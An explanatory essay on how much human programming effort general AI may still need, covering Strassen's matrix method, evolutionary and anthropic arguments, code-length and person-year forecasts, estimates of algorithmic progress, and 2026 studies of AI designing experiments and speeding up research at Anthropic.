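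Some people who want new methods argue that language models can only recombine what they already contain. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares them to a dense net that always has small holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit concepts and rules, and says its system suggested a strong, flexible sheet with overlapping scales like those on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design. The 2026 proofs are also hard to reconcile with Cao's claim, unless "recombining" is broad enough to include most of what mathematicians do.

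### In which senses have AI systems matched people?

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. By the charter's definition, AGI had not arrived in 2026. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with several steps. Results from the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests, which leave out physical jobs, also support this conclusion.

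If "as well as humans" means solving difficult problems in subjects that people have written about extensively, models have matched most adults and have surpassed experts in mathematics. They can also explain these subjects.

ARC Prize uses a definition closer to the question of programmer effort: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met this standard in short games with fixed rules, when efficiency was measured by the number of actions. Nobody has shown the same for a new job or for driving, where a general learner would have to reach a teenager's level in 50 hours. People are still far more efficient if we count everything a system read or watched beforehand.

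The other difference is time. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so the test measures what someone can learn in about ten minutes. An adult may spend five years becoming a nurse or an engineer, using what they learned in the first year to understand the second. A test of this longer kind of learning would put a model in one unfamiliar job for months, with no engineers preparing exercises for it, and compare it with a person who started on the same day.

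## If a short learning algorithm exists, how hard is it to find?

No AI system has yet shown that it can learn a new job over several months as a person does. A short program might be enough for this, but short programs can take a very long time to find.

Matrix multiplication is a good example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of the work in running a neural network. For two tables with two rows and two columns each, the ordinary method takes eight multiplications, and people used it for more than a century. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. If the first table has $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ below them, and the second has $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ in the same places, the seven products are:

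$$
\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= (a+d)(e+h) & p_2 &= (c+d)\,e & p_3 &= a\,(f-h) & p_4 &= d\,(g-e)\\
p_5 &= (a+b)\,h & p_6 &= (c-a)(e+f) & p_7 &= (b-d)(g+h)
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding and subtracting these products gives every number in the answer. For example, the top left number should be $ae + bg$, which equals $p_1 + p_4 - p_5 + p_7$.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the method in a few minutes, but finding it is much harder. Each product multiplies a sum of numbers from one table by a sum of numbers from the other. If each number can be added, subtracted or left out, there are 1,600 different products (ignoring signs) and about $5 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose seven of them. A computer that tested a billion choices a second would need about 170 years. Strassen found the method by reasoning instead, and he had started out trying to prove that eight products were the minimum.

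In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes gives other examples to answer people who think somebody would already have found a much better learning algorithm if one existed. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. In 2025, nobody had yet won the million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found the proof with Claude in November 2026, 167 years after the conjecture.

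### Evolution managed it without trying

Optimists often point out that evolution has already produced human intelligence, without foresight and without aiming at it. Engineers can plan, test ideas directly and copy what evolution made, so they should need far less time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have made versions of this argument.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with using human evolution to judge how hard such an algorithm is to find. Only intelligent beings can ask how they evolved, so they will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however unlikely that was. Suppose there are $10^{22}$ suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in a thousand, it appears on $10^{19}$ of them. If it evolves on one in $10^{22}$, it appears on about one. The inhabitants see a success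 in either case, but in the second case evolution was extremely lucky, and engineers might need similar luck.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who exist. All of these observers will find that intelligence evolved, so they can't infer from their own existence how likely that was. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who might have existed. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so their existence is very strong evidence that it does. But this assumption also favours any theory that predicts more observers, even without other evidence, and many philosophers find that hard to accept.

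Shulman and Bostrom also look at abilities that evolved more than once. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours over 300 million years ago, make tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses can solve puzzles and open jars. People could have existed without clever octopuses, so human observers weren't bound to find them. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

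The repeated evolution of clever animals can't show how likely the earlier steps were, such as the origin of life, because octopuses and people inherited those steps from a common ancestor. This matters little to engineers, who don't have to create life first. The larger problem is that the last step, from clever animals to beings that can learn algebra, apparently happened only once. That step may have been a matter of luck, and the evolution of octopuses and crows can't show how likely it was.

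The timing of evolution gives another clue, which the physicist Brandon Carter and later Robin Hanson studied. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open several locks by trying random combinations, and each lock would usually take far longer than an hour. On the rare occasions when the burglar opens them all, the successes tend to be spread evenly over the hour. With $n$ hard locks and a total time $T$, the average time left at the end is

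$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

Life on Earth has had about 4 billion years and may have roughly another billion before the Sun makes the planet too hot. That would make the total time available, $T$, about 5 billion years and the number of hard steps, $n$, about 4. Animals have had nervous systems for only about 600 million years, which is less than the average gap between hard steps, so probably few of those steps came after nervous systems appeared. This is a rough estimate from a single planet, but it makes a long series of lucky steps in the evolution of the brain less likely.

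Even if evolution didn't need much luck, it needed an enormous search. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take a computer running at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. Even the low figure means about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations, three trillion times as many as a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. Engineers could skip a lot of this, because evolution also shaped immune systems and often selected for things other than intelligence. But nobody knows how much they could skip, so the evolutionary argument is better evidence that a search can succeed than that people have enough computing power to run one.

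### How many lines, and how many ideas?

Several programmers have guessed how long the finished program will be. John Carmack, who wrote much of the video games Doom and Quake and now works on AI, said in a 2022 podcast interview that it would probably take tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. Chollet has guessed fewer than 10,000, and thinks that anyone who knew those lines in the 1980s could have built general AI. Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, doubts that a program of a thousand lines or fewer will ever achieve general AI, though he thinks researchers should work as if one could.

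These guesses are closer than they look, since a program of about 10,000 lines would nearly fit all three. Karpathy's nanochat is already almost that long. At 50 lines a day, one programmer could write that many in 200 working days, so if the guesses are right, nearly all the work is in finding out what to write.

People disagree far more about how many ideas are missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks we may still need one or two big ones. In the 1980s, the mathematician Jack Schwartz said at a debate about AI that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away", which Nielsen calls a perfect response.

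*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main discoveries that led to current language models. Four of them date from 2010 or later: modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning. At this rate of about one every four years, two more discoveries would take eight years and a hundred would take four centuries.

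The post uses a different method to estimate the wait for a new approach as important as the transformer. It assumes that the present moment is a random point in the gap between two such discoveries. If $t$ years have passed since the last one, the chance of having to wait more than another $r$ years is

$$\frac{t}{t+r}.$$

The transformer was nine years old, so there was an even chance that the next such discovery would come within nine years and a 25% chance that it would come within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so there was an even chance of something as important within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. The post concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take seriously the chance of general AI within a few years.

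This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks general AI is safely far away because it needs a new approach. But the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another discovery as important as the transformer, and it doesn't show that one more discovery would be enough. It also measures years rather than work. AI has far more researchers than it had nine years ago, so the next nine years could involve many more person-years of work than the last nine.

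### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes makes one of the few forecasts in person-years. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. Once a system based on this core starts doing impressive things that existing AI can't, he expects it to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He reads *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress in LLMs, as implying millions of person-years for the same improvement.

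One of Byrnes's reasons is that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating text, which quickly makes them useful but makes it unclear how to get them much further. A system with the core would have to work things out for itself, more like AlphaZero did. It would look useless for a long time, but anything that let it reach human understanding should also take it further. He adds that once researchers understood the main idea, they could look up many of the smaller tricks in the about 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written on how the brain works.

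In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. LLMs have a simple core too, and a 30-page guide could explain much of it, yet developing them this far took many years of research. He expects the first versions of any new approach to be inefficient and need huge computers, and thinks it will take a while to make them as efficient as a brain. He also draws a different lesson from game-playing programs, which took many years to get from beating ordinary players to beating champions. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

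Another commenter argues that evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might combine, say, twenty separate innovations. Researchers could find a few, build something impressive, and still have a lot of work left. Someone else replies that the steam engine also developed through a series of working versions, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be similar, and that LLMs would already be better at anything a half-finished version could do.

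The steam engine shows that Byrnes could be right about the last stage, but Greenblatt has the better case on the total effort. Byrnes says that most of the work comes before the first impressive results, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. At $200,000 per person-year, each billion dollars pays for 5,000 person-years, more than twice the effort that went into Cyc. His figure of 30 person-years would cover only the end of a much longer search. In mid-2025, he guessed that the search would last another 5 to 25 years.

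### What past progress consisted of

Many researchers contributed to LLMs, even though the core of one fits in a short guide. The usual measure of their progress is how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. One study estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

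Most changes made little difference. New ways of normalizing signals or marking word positions, for instance, each saved less than half of the computation. Improvements also overlapped. Their separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold over the older type of network, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The biggest gains came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. One was the transformer itself, which replaced a design called the LSTM. At one fairly low level of performance the transformer was about 8 times more efficient, and at a somewhat higher level it was 29 times more efficient. The other was a correction to how developers divided computation between a larger network and more training text. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022, in a paper known as Chinchilla. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the gains were:

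| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else counted | about 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. These figures are extrapolated very far, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. They also leave out later training on feedback and practice tasks. But if they are roughly right, a few short ideas mattered far more than a long series of small ones.

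The results also show why a short idea can take a lot of computation to find. Someone who compared a transformer with an LSTM on a small computer would have seen a useful improvement, but one smaller than 352-fold. The mistake that Chinchilla corrected hardly mattered in small models, and finding it required training many large ones. A better learning algorithm could already be in a published paper and look unremarkable because nobody has tried it at a large enough scale.

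In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have improved efficiency less than tenfold. He tests his account on nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could come from hardware 6 times cheaper, a learning algorithm 5 times better, code 2.5 times more efficient, and data 8 times better. He made up this division to see whether his account was plausible, and he has never trained an LLM.

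People who do train them often report faster progress. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Together these add up to perhaps 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that part of that figure comes from work to keep new hardware running efficiently, which other people would count as growth in computing power.

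Other estimates are higher still. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They combined many tests into a single scale of ability, then, as Epoch AI explains, separated the improvement due to more computation from that due to better software. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that catch up with earlier leaders. A commenter on that post replied that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

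In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. But he thought computation might still be the most important resource for AI research, which fits the evidence that researchers need large experiments to discover which ideas work.

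These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data. Much of the human work behind recent progress may therefore have gone into choosing texts and writing practice tasks. A team could skip some of that work if it needed only the central algorithm, but not if it wanted to match current LLMs without a better one.

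### When AI designs the experiments

AI systems now do much of the programming in AI research, but finding a new algorithm also takes good judgement about which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this judgement separately from programming skill. They wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing data for a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI being tested described experiments in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The tested AI then decided what to try next. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

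Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts with experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, with the same AI writing their code, and the best attempt became the standard. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

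The best models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months over the whole period.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 92% of their submissions tuned or combined known methods, and the other 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and hardware to produce a new paradigm. The test therefore shows that models have become very good at ordinary research, but leaves open whether they can invent something as new as the transformer was.

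The tasks also made research easier than usual by giving a clear score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell by about half. The best human experts were also better at recognising when an improvement was only noise, because they measured how much results varied between identical runs.

The models also didn't have to choose which problems were worth studying. That ability is harder to score because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test of it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with those answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

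### Does the human work then come to an end?

METR studied how much AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. The overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the public version of the study leaves out most of the evidence METR thought most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

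Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR thought this was very weak evidence. But even if they were right, a much smaller speed-up for the whole company would make sense. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.54$$

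of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8-fold. However fast the AI became, the speed-up could never exceed 2-fold until it also took over some of the other half.

That other half determines whether the programmers' work ever ends. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that in September 2026, in about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. It didn't work fully autonomously in any part the company measured. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

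Byrnes doubted in 2025 that LLMs would ever get much further than this. He expected them to help find the next approach only as ordinary research tools do, like Google or a programming library. The 2026 results make that less likely, because an AI chose experiments more efficiently than an expert, which a search engine can't do. But he could still be right that LLMs won't discover the next approach themselves, because nobody has shown an AI inventing a fundamentally new way to learn.

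If AI eventually takes over the rest of the programming, human effort could be finite even if no short learning algorithm exists. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine able to design better machines than people can would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Such a machine might spend millions of machine-years writing separate code for every subject, as Cyc's staff tried to do, and none of that work would count as programmer effort.

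The total human effort stays finite only if AI takes over the work completely or the human work on each improvement shrinks quickly enough, as with the effort for each new domain. If people still do 5% of the work on every improvement, their total effort keeps growing for as long as there are improvements to make. They might choose to keep some of that work, such as deciding what the systems are for and checking that they are safe.
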